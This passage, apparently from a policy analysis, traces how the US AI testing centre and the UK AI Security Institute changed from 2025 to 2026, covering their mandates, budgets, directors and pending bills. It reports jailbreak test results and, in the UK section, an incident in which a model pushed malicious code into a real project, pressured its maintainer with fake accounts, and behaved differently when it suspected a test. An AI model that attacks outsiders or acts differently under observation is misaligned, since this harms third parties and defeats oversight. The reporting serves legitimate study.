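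These were serious assignments, and the centre invited outside experts to help with them as staff, guest researchers or non-profit partners. But the plan set no quotas or deadlines for testing. The centre also had to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, but had to publish the results only "as appropriate".

The centre published its first evaluation of a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

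CAISI's further evaluations in 2026 were more than propaganda. It ran its own tests of the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and compared the results with the developer's figures. Its findings were partly favourable. GLM-5.2 looked harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards anyway (NIST, 2026). A later evaluation, of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, measured how far models get through the stages of building a working cyberattack. NIST gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% and ranked it above GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at such attacks.

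Evaluating Chinese models is safety work, because an American can download Kimi K3 as easily as anyone else. But the shift to Chinese models changed what the public learned from the centre. Under its first name, the institute and its British counterpart tested American models before their release and published the results. In NIST's list of publications, the evaluations published since the renaming that name a single company's model are of Chinese models.

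### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but changed its mind within days. Accounts of the reason differ. International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the White House pushed Burns out after four days because senior advisers who had not known of the appointment worried about Burns's ties to an AI company. MeriTalk, summarising the same report, names the company as Anthropic. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports Commerce officials as saying that the department selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

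The replacement, Chris Fall, was an experienced science administrator. He had worked at the Office of Naval Research, headed the Energy Department's Office of Science, and been a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on 30 June, also became acting head of the centre.

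Whichever account of Burns's departure is right, nobody outside the executive branch had to agree to it, so the episode supports the low score for veto strength. Successive short appointments also make it harder for a centre to resist instructions from its superiors.

### The June 2026 order and the halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. He directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

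The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, who had led the administration's AI policy until March, won the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

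The order gave the centre no role. That spring the centre had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A person familiar with the matter told Axios (2026) that the centre had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements shortly after posting it, while the White House was still working on the order.

The centre then stopped publishing reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to pause these reports while the government implemented the new order. The centre would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials believed that the order had assigned a new group work the centre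 was already doing.

The officials' stated concern was itself about safety. They feared that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities might help someone exploit them. But that is a reason to edit reports, and testers can briefly summarise their findings without explaining how to carry out an attack.

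Some of the resistance came from Trump's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre continue its work alongside the agency and publish as much of it as possible. Budd argued that open results help other researchers, and that the centre had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models in its reports.

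By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the centre too broadly as having stopped publishing its research. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported pause, and it later published on another Z.ai model that had appeared in August. In the autumn it released advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of advanced models. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide to public comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do, and measuring it is central to judging whether a model makes weapons easier to build.

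The centre's technical partnerships continued too. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale developed it under a February 2025 agreement with the centre and told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best got about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use.

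The centre can still publish guidance, help build tests and report on Chinese models. But the pause seems to have ended the prospect of public reports on what the centre finds in American models before their release.

### A third name and a line to the White House

In late September 2026 Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It required the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the order applied the existing legal definition of AI to the new term and gave the White House science adviser 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress.

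The centre accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its mission hardly changed. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Only the first of the two renamings came with a new mission, so judging the centre by its name would overstate the importance of the second.

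On 4 October, Trump announced a group to coordinate federal AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them runs Commerce or NIST. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and they deal with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

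The Force builds on a voluntary accord that Trump reached with leading AI companies days earlier, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied. The testing centre would be an obvious choice to do the checking.

Instead, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. The AP did not name the office, so it may or may not be connected to the Force. Critics told the AP that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry.

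### Conversion, starvation or both

The June 2025 change to the centre counts in Hacker's favour. Lutnick gave the centre a new mission in a new text, which is formal revision even though the office survived. A defender of Mahoney and Thelen could reply that the rules that matter are in NIST's statute, which nobody changed, and that Lutnick converted the centre within those rules. But the statute was not the text scored at the start, and coding in advance should prevent a switch to another text after the result is known. The difference between revision and conversion is also small when a Secretary can issue a new mission in a press statement.

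The events of 2026 are a clearer test of conversion, because the mission text barely changed after June 2025. Vetoes were still weak, and discretion was still high because none of the six tasks obliges the centre to publish a result or test a given model. Mahoney and Thelen's table again predicts conversion. The halt to public reports fits, because officials deliberately changed what the centre did without changing its text. The informal reporting line also fits. It needed no new text, and the public learned of it only because former officials talked.

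The June 2026 order does not fit the table. It set up a second testing process beside the centre's, which some officials thought duplicated the centre's work. This is layering, which Mahoney and Thelen expect only where defenders are strong, but nobody could have stopped Trump from closing the centre or giving it the new job. His reason may have had little to do with the centre's defences. Cyber testing needs access to secrets that the NSA has, and the centre's mission limits it to leading "unclassified evaluations". The Journal reported that the Treasury Secretary and Cairncross won an internal contest over who would review models, which suggests rivalry between officials as another explanation. The table does not account for access to secrets or for rivalry between officials.

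The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki article, gives the same figure for the centre's first budget, in March 2024. If that is right, the budget stayed the same while companies released many more models and those models became far more capable. By Galvin and Hacker's definition, this is drift. There was at least one attempt to update the budget, when OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But the evidence that anyone deliberately held the budget down is weak, and Mahoney and Thelen expect drift only where vetoes are strong.

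Conversion and starvation both occurred, but conversion explains more. A centre that only lacked money and staff would publish less about everything. This one kept writing guidance and publishing about Chinese models, while officials told it to stop reporting on its model reviews. Access might explain part of the pattern, since anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, while testing an unreleased American model depends on the company providing it. But the institute published joint tests of American models in 2024 under voluntary agreements, so access alone did not prevent publication.

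How much the centre has eroded depends on which of its functions one considers. The government still tests models for dangerous abilities, and with the NSA involved it may test them for cyber risks more thoroughly than in 2024. But the public, other researchers and most of Congress can see much less of what it finds about American models. That is a substantial loss for an institute meant to advance a science, because other scientists cannot check or build on results they never see.

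The order and the institute differed in more than how precisely they were worded. The order imposed duties on companies, and Republicans had campaigned against it, while the institute asked companies to cooperate voluntarily, and some of the largest liked working with it. Opponents might have repealed the order and kept the institute even if the order had been vague and the institute's mandate precise. Two cases are too few to show whether the wording or these other differences explain why the institute outlived the order.

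### What NIST's statute protected

The centre's parent, NIST, has a much stronger legal basis than the centre. Congress created NIST's predecessor in 1901, and a law passed at the start of 2021 gave NIST specific duties on AI, including support for technical standards and a voluntary framework for managing risk. Closing NIST or removing those duties would take an act of Congress.

This protection partly extended to the centre. When Trump revoked Biden's order, the institute was still legally part of NIST, which had a budget and a reason to work on AI. When Fall resigned, NIST's director could take over the same day. Much of what the centre still publishes is guidelines and methods of measurement, the kind of work assigned to NIST by statute.

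But the statute does not mention the centre, and it does not require NIST to test any company's model or publish the results. So nothing in it stopped officials when they replaced a director, rewrote the mission or halted the reports. Bills to write the centre into law would change this to varying degrees.

Evaluations of Chinese models continued, most likely because the administration wanted them, though they have no more basis in NIST's statute than evaluations of American models do. This is evidence against the view that the guidance survived because it had a statutory basis and the public reports stopped because they lacked one. Political demand may explain the surviving guidance too, since companies find common testing methods useful and the action plan had called for some.

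NIST also has other places to put testing work. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Some of the centre's work could continue there if the centre closed, which could make closing it easier to defend.

### Whether closeness to the president could help

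Some observers see an opportunity in the centre's informal line to the White House, telling the Associated Press that moving AI safety officials closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The idea is reasonable. The centre lost its place in the June order during negotiations inside the White House, and an office that isn't represented in such negotiations tends to lose out. Its budget is also so small that one sympathetic official could double it without much effect on anything else. And if the administration decides to check whether companies are keeping their September promises, it will need people who know how to test models.

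The record so far supports the critics more. White House officials reportedly pushed out Burns and told the centre to stop issuing public reports, and both decisions weakened it. The centre did have a patron with access to the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) put Commerce Secretary Lutnick among the people running AI policy in June and described him standing beside Trump at a summit press conference. Yet the president's main order on AI testing, issued the same month, left out the centre that Lutnick had renamed. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. A testing body that answers informally to the White House is more exposed to that problem than one with a fixed reporting line.

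A larger budget, a permanent director or a published report on an American model would each support the hopeful view. In early November 2026, the budget was still $10 million, Raman was still acting director, and the White House had declined to answer specific questions about the centre.

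## The bills to write the US centre into law

Several members of Congress want to establish the centre in statute. That would raise its veto strength, because a Commerce Secretary could no longer close it or rewrite its mission alone. The statute's wording would determine how much discretion officials keep. No such bill had become law by early December 2026, so this case is a forecast, coded before anyone could fit the coding to the result.

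### Where the bills stand

The bill that has got furthest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with three other Republicans and a Democrat. It would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none. The full House has yet to vote, and the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action by mid-November. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

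The Senate has a different bill, S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in February with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and one more senator from each party. It was still in committee at the end of August, according to the bill-tracking site Modern Action.

In October Cantwell asked for more, publishing principles under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would check those models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she had no legislative text yet, and that the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was writing an AI bill without her. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators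 were also discussing whether the Commerce Secretary should be able to require developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January. A 2027 bill may therefore require more of the centre than either of these two bills, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

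### What the two texts require

The wording to code is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced Obernolte's original text. The committee then added three short amendments.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | "Shall", with no number or deadline | A listed function, using public or volunteered information |
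| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publishing test results | "May", as the director sees fit | "May", and only in aggregate |
| Required reports | Yearly, to two committees of Congress | Yearly, to the same committees, on the work of an advisory consortium |
| Head of the centre | The Commerce Secretary appoints a director; nothing on removal | No separate head; NIST's director is responsible |
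| Money authorized | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | No sum |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | None |

The House bill uses "shall" for almost all of the director's duties. The director shall evaluate models from American developers and from those in adversary countries, help companies close security holes, and track how American and foreign capabilities compare. But the bill sets no minimum number of evaluations, so one of each kind would arguably satisfy it. The director also decides which models these duties cover, by publishing a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system" within 180 days. Other officials, including the White House science adviser and the Director of National Intelligence, have to take part in writing it. Judges still mostly leave this sort of delegated power to agencies after *Loper Bright*, so a narrow definition could shrink the testing duty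 without an amendment.

The provision on publication is headed "Optional publication". The centre could publish information a company had shared only if the company agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. The yearly report to Congress would have to cover the centre's budget and goals, gaps in its staff and any new capabilities that matter for national security, but it would not have to include any test results.

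The Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director through the director of NIST. The bill sets no term of office and has no provision on dismissal. In American law, the power to appoint an official usually includes the power to remove them.

The Senate bill leaves even more to the centre's discretion. The centre's stated mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Its 17 functions range from studying safeguards against AI-assisted weapons to listing occupations that need more training, and a director could meet most of them by publishing guides. Much of the testing for dangerous abilities would go to a separate programme that NIST and the Energy Department would run together for seven years. The centre itself would be permanent but have little duty to test, whereas the House bill would impose a duty to test that expires.

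The Senate bill would also restrict a company's confidential material to the company and the centre. This could keep the material from the White House, but it would make joint testing with the NSA harder.

### How "safety" dropped out of the purpose

In 2024 the same House committee approved an earlier bill for such a centre. Its purpose was American leadership in evaluating "the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. In April 2026 Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8516* (2026), a broad AI bill that still included security and safety in the centre's purpose. By June the purpose was only leadership in evaluating "artificial intelligence systems". The word "safety" does not appear in the committee's substitute text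 or in the Senate bill's 17 functions. Briefly's *Tech bills of the week* connects the Senate wording to Trump's action plan and to the centre's new name.

The legal effect is probably small. A purpose clause creates no duties, and the House text still directs the centre to measure "risks related to artificial intelligence systems", which is broad enough to include a model that escapes its developer's control. The text also mentions robustness and interpretability. But people who thought a director had abandoned safety work would have less statutory language to cite.

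Valerie Foushee, the Democrat among the original sponsors, proposed adding "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the threats the centre must address (House Science Committee, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment, and the committee's summary describes it only as a proposal on child safety. The committee accepted an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that has the centre assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. That puts one of the main worries about loss of control back into the text, but only as a trend to follow, with no requirement to test any model.

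### What the tables predict

| | The centre in December 2026 | The centre under the House bill |
|---|---|---|
| To rewrite the rule | Commerce Secretary | House, 60 senators and president, until the law expires |
| To apply it differently | Director or Commerce Secretary | Director or Commerce Secretary |
| To withdraw the money | Commerce Secretary, within the budget Congress gives | House, Senate or president, by refusing to renew it |
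| Veto strength | Weak | Strong against a rewrite, weak against a new interpretation |
| Discretion | High | High |
| Mahoney and Thelen predict | Conversion | No single prediction |
| Hacker predicts | Formal revision | Conversion |

The bill would make the centre much harder to formally abolish or revise, but officials would be just as free to reinterpret its mandate. In Hacker's table, that moves the centre from formal revision to conversion. Mahoney and Thelen's table would predict drift if the centre's allies could also stop officials from reinterpreting the mandate.

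Some members of Congress might fill that role. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus with Whitesides as a co-chair (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). They could hold briefings and ask awkward questions about the yearly report. But Senator Budd asked the White House in June to let the centre keep publishing, and its public reports on American models have not resumed. Allies in Congress who can only make requests do not have a veto, so Hacker's prediction is the firmer of the two.

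If the House bill had been law for the past two years, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could not have replaced the centre's name and mission with a press statement. Trump's September renaming order applies only where the law allows, so it would not have changed the name either. But the White House could still have pushed out a director after four days, and officials could have halted the public reports.

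The bill would have helped most in June 2026, when the president's order on AI testing gave the centre no role. It entitles the director to take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy. It also allows classified evaluations, whereas the centre's current mission, as listed by NIST, is to lead unclassified ones. The NSA might still have been given the work, but the centre would have taken part in the discussions.

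If Congress passes the House bill as written, the centre will probably keep its name and text while its work shifts towards whichever duties suit the administration of the day. Any administration is likely to want the centre to compare Chinese and American models. The forecast would be supported if, two years after enactment, the centre had published evaluations of Chinese models and few or none of American ones. Regular public results on American models would count against it. So would a new law that kept the centre but moved its testing elsewhere, because that would be layering. Obernolte has already co-sponsored a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set up a national framework for developing and deploying advanced models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

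The forecast for the Senate bill is also conversion. The bill gives the centre a mission so close to ordinary standards work that it could stop testing models and still do what Congress asked. Anyone measuring erosion against the 2023 institute would have to count part of the loss from the day the bill passed.

### Authorized money and actual money

An authorization sets out what Congress may spend, but the money comes from a separate appropriation, usually made each year, and the two need not match. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, although no statute authorized it. The House bill's $20 million would double that only if the appropriators agreed each year. They could also provide nothing, as Congress has done since the 1990s with another technology office that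 remains in law. The April bill would have created the centre only if money was available.

Nobody at the committee's meeting defended $20 million as enough. Obernolte called the sum in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. The chairman, Brian Babin, agreed that the centre needed more. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he said the right sum might be higher than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

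A larger package that Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is the same $100 million a year. The package would also override many state AI laws, so some supporters of a well-funded centre will vote against it.

The House bill also limits the Secretary to hiring 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Read literally, the limit might also cover the centre's ordinary staff, because it applies to the whole subsection on hiring, though Obernolte treated it as a cap on experts. He offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that one too.

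Neither number grows over time. Twenty million dollars will buy less in 2032 than in 2027, and 15 experts will probably have many more models to test. Even a director who wanted to test everything would test a shrinking share of them, which is drift in Galvin and Hacker's sense. Conversion would then be easier to excuse, because a director who stopped testing the American models could blame the budget.

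### Changes in wording that would alter the forecast

The simplest improvement would be to replace "may" with "shall" in the clause on publication. Congress could require a summary of every evaluation of a released model within, say, 60 days, and let the centre leave out details that would help an attacker. Officials could not then lawfully repeat the halt of June 2026. They would have much less discretion because the law would fix the centre's most important output. Mahoney and Thelen's prediction would become layering, and Hacker's would move from conversion towards drift if the centre also gained strong supporters.

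Requiring publication could reduce the centre's access to models, because developers submit them voluntarily and some might stop if a bad result were certain to become public. Congress would also have to narrow the clause that lets companies withhold consent, or a published summary could be nearly empty. Compulsory testing would solve the access problem, but the bill expressly denies the director any regulatory power, and a version that granted it would be unlikely to pass a committee unanimously.

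A second change would name the dangers the centre must test for, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and attempts to escape human control, and require those tests for every leading American model. This would stop a director from spending the whole budget on Chinese models. But a detailed list written in 2026 may look outdated by 2029. The committee's text, dated 22 June, lists seven kinds of security threat, including jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Three days later, members were already adding standards for AI agents and the assessment of automated AI research.

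Congress could let the director add tests but never remove them. This would prevent a director from quietly deleting the hard ones, but the list could only grow, and a centre with $20 million would spend more and more of it on tests that are no longer informative. A better rule would let the director retire a test after publishing the reasons and giving Congress time to object.

Congress could also give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. That would strengthen the defenders' control over how officials apply the law, which is the House bill's weakest point. If the duties stayed loose, Mahoney and Thelen's table would then predict drift. But the clause would also protect a poor director, and the Supreme Court has struck down similar protections for the heads of some agencies. A milder clause could require the Secretary to explain any dismissal to both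 committees in writing. That would not prevent a dismissal, but the requirement would have been awkward for the White House in the spring of 2026.

MeriTalk reported that Obernolte wanted to make the centre's work permanent, but a law enacted in 2027 would expire in 2032. The centre's opponents could then end its statutory protection just by blocking a renewal bill. The Commerce Secretary could still keep the centre open under the department's own powers, as happens now.

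The expiry date could still be justified if Congress makes the duties precise, because renewal would force members to replace outdated tests. The duties in the present text are loose and therefore less likely to become outdated, so the expiry date mostly adds risk.

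## The UK AI Security Institute, a body without a statute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is coded the same as the US centre on both veto points and interpretive discretion. Ministers can rewrite its mission without Parliament's approval, and the mission leaves almost everything to the people who run it. Yet American officials stopped the US centre from reporting on its model reviews, while the British institute grew and kept publishing, even when the results embarrassed a leading developer. The two conditions are therefore not enough to predict erosion.

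### Ministers created it and can move it

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which was less than a year old, into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute's founding text, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament without needing a vote. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The department's policy staff kept the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, so the institute focused more on safety than the taskforce had.

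That mission was also loosely defined. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* says it was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The founding paper planned tests for dangerous abilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. But it set no quota or deadline for tests, and the institute could not demand a model from a company. Mahoney and Thelen's table therefore predicts conversion, and Hacker's predicts formal revision.

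Andy Burnham used this freedom soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026. On 22 July he broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The public learned of the move from a fact sheet, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). An American president would normally need Congress's approval to break up a department.

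### The new name in February 2025

In February 2025, with Labour now in government, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to study crimes that AI makes easier. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the team alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

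The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune interpreted Kyle's remarks as echoing the Trump administration, which was urging other governments to be less risk-averse.

Kyle (2025) presented the change as a clarification, writing to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the government's announcement that its focus had been on security from the start. The government added in a ministerial statement, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, a wording that kept loss of control within the institute's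 work.

Critics thought the change went deeper. AI Now, an American research group that often criticises the technology industry, objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the government turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, even though weaknesses in these systems could endanger national security. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society.

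The institute's earlier work mostly supports Hogarth. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced results from the institute's first published tests of leading models, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and autonomous behaviour, but not bias. Bias, which the government later dropped, appeared in the founding plans but had little place in the institute's main tests.

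Someone should still be doing that work, but it isn't clear that anyone is. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) described the law on discrimination and other AI harms to people's rights as patchy and confused, with no single body to coordinate regulators. The committee credited the government with reducing some risks, "especially around national security".

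### What the institute has done since

The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs. His *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) set out the government's wider plans at the same time. The Associated Press put the institute's budget at about eight times the US centre's $10 million, which implies roughly $80 million a year. Its funding may grow, because the government's latest budget provides £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced the money, gave no separate figure for the institute.

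Its publications also became more specific. In its first results, in 2024, the institute withheld the names of the five models it had tested. By spring 2026 it was publishing evaluations of named American models. According to AISI's list of publications, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The US centre now publishes such results only for Chinese models.

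The institute also studies Chinese models and compares them with the leading closed ones. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap helps governments estimate how long they have to prepare after a closed model shows a dangerous ability.

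Other work by the institute goes well beyond espionage and crime, despite fears that "security" would come to mean only those. The institute published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, and a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and doing what their developers intend.

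The clearest evidence of the institute's independence is its report on a test that went wrong. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July 2026 and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute found that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, it attacked just as often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they think an attack is real.

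The report was awkward for Anthropic, whose cooperation the institute needs, and for the institute, which had let an AI system attack an outsider. An office that wanted to please the industry or protect its minister would have had good reason to keep the report private.

The institute's work therefore stayed mostly the same after the renaming, though its scope narrowed slightly. AISI's *AI Security Institute* describes its current mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and developing and testing ways to reduce them. This mission is as loosely defined as the 2023 version, and the staff still do the work the founders intended.

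Mahoney and Thelen's prediction of conversion has failed so far. Hacker's table better predicts the form of change, since ministers openly changed the institute's name and priorities in 2025 and its department in 2026. But little erosion followed either change. Weak vetoes and loose rules make a body easy to redirect, but neither table can predict whether the people in charge will want to do so.

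### The promise to legislate

The institute's weakest point is that it relies on companies to hand over their models. In July 2024, Labour's first King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). No such bill appeared. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included bills on cybersecurity, digital identity and facial recognition, but no AI bill (Jones, 2026).

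Burnham's government has sounded more willing to legislate but has not committed to it. Narayan (2026), in a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

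On 19 October the government then tried a shorter route, proposing an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already close to passing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly. Under that reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

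Smith objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain depends on foreign models. He cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies already delay or withhold 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The second objection seems weaker than the first, because 7% is a small share and a government that cannot test a model has little basis for relying on it. But leaving so much to regulations makes the clause easy to weaken. Without any change to the act, a later minister could write narrow regulations or never use the power.

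The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November the government still spoke of the bill as not yet passed and planned another amendment.

Even if it passes, it will not be the law Labour promised in 2024. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of advanced AI. Its list of ten gaps includes the lack of legal powers to obtain models or halt a release, and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. The MPs praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before its release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

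### What a British statute would add

An act that gave the institute its own powers could close several of these gaps. But it would protect the institute less than a similar American statute, because a Commons majority is enough to repeal it. No Parliament can bind a later one, and British courts cannot strike down an act. The Lords can only delay a repeal, and by convention they do not block a promise from the winning party's manifesto. The coalition that took office in May 2010 repealed the previous government's Identity Cards Act by that December.

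The table compares the institute with a hypothetical version governed by a detailed act that would list the tests it must run and require it to publish the results.

| | The institute in December 2026 | The institute under a detailed British act |
|---|---|---|
| To rewrite the rule | Prime minister or responsible minister | Governing party, usually after a delay if the Lords object |
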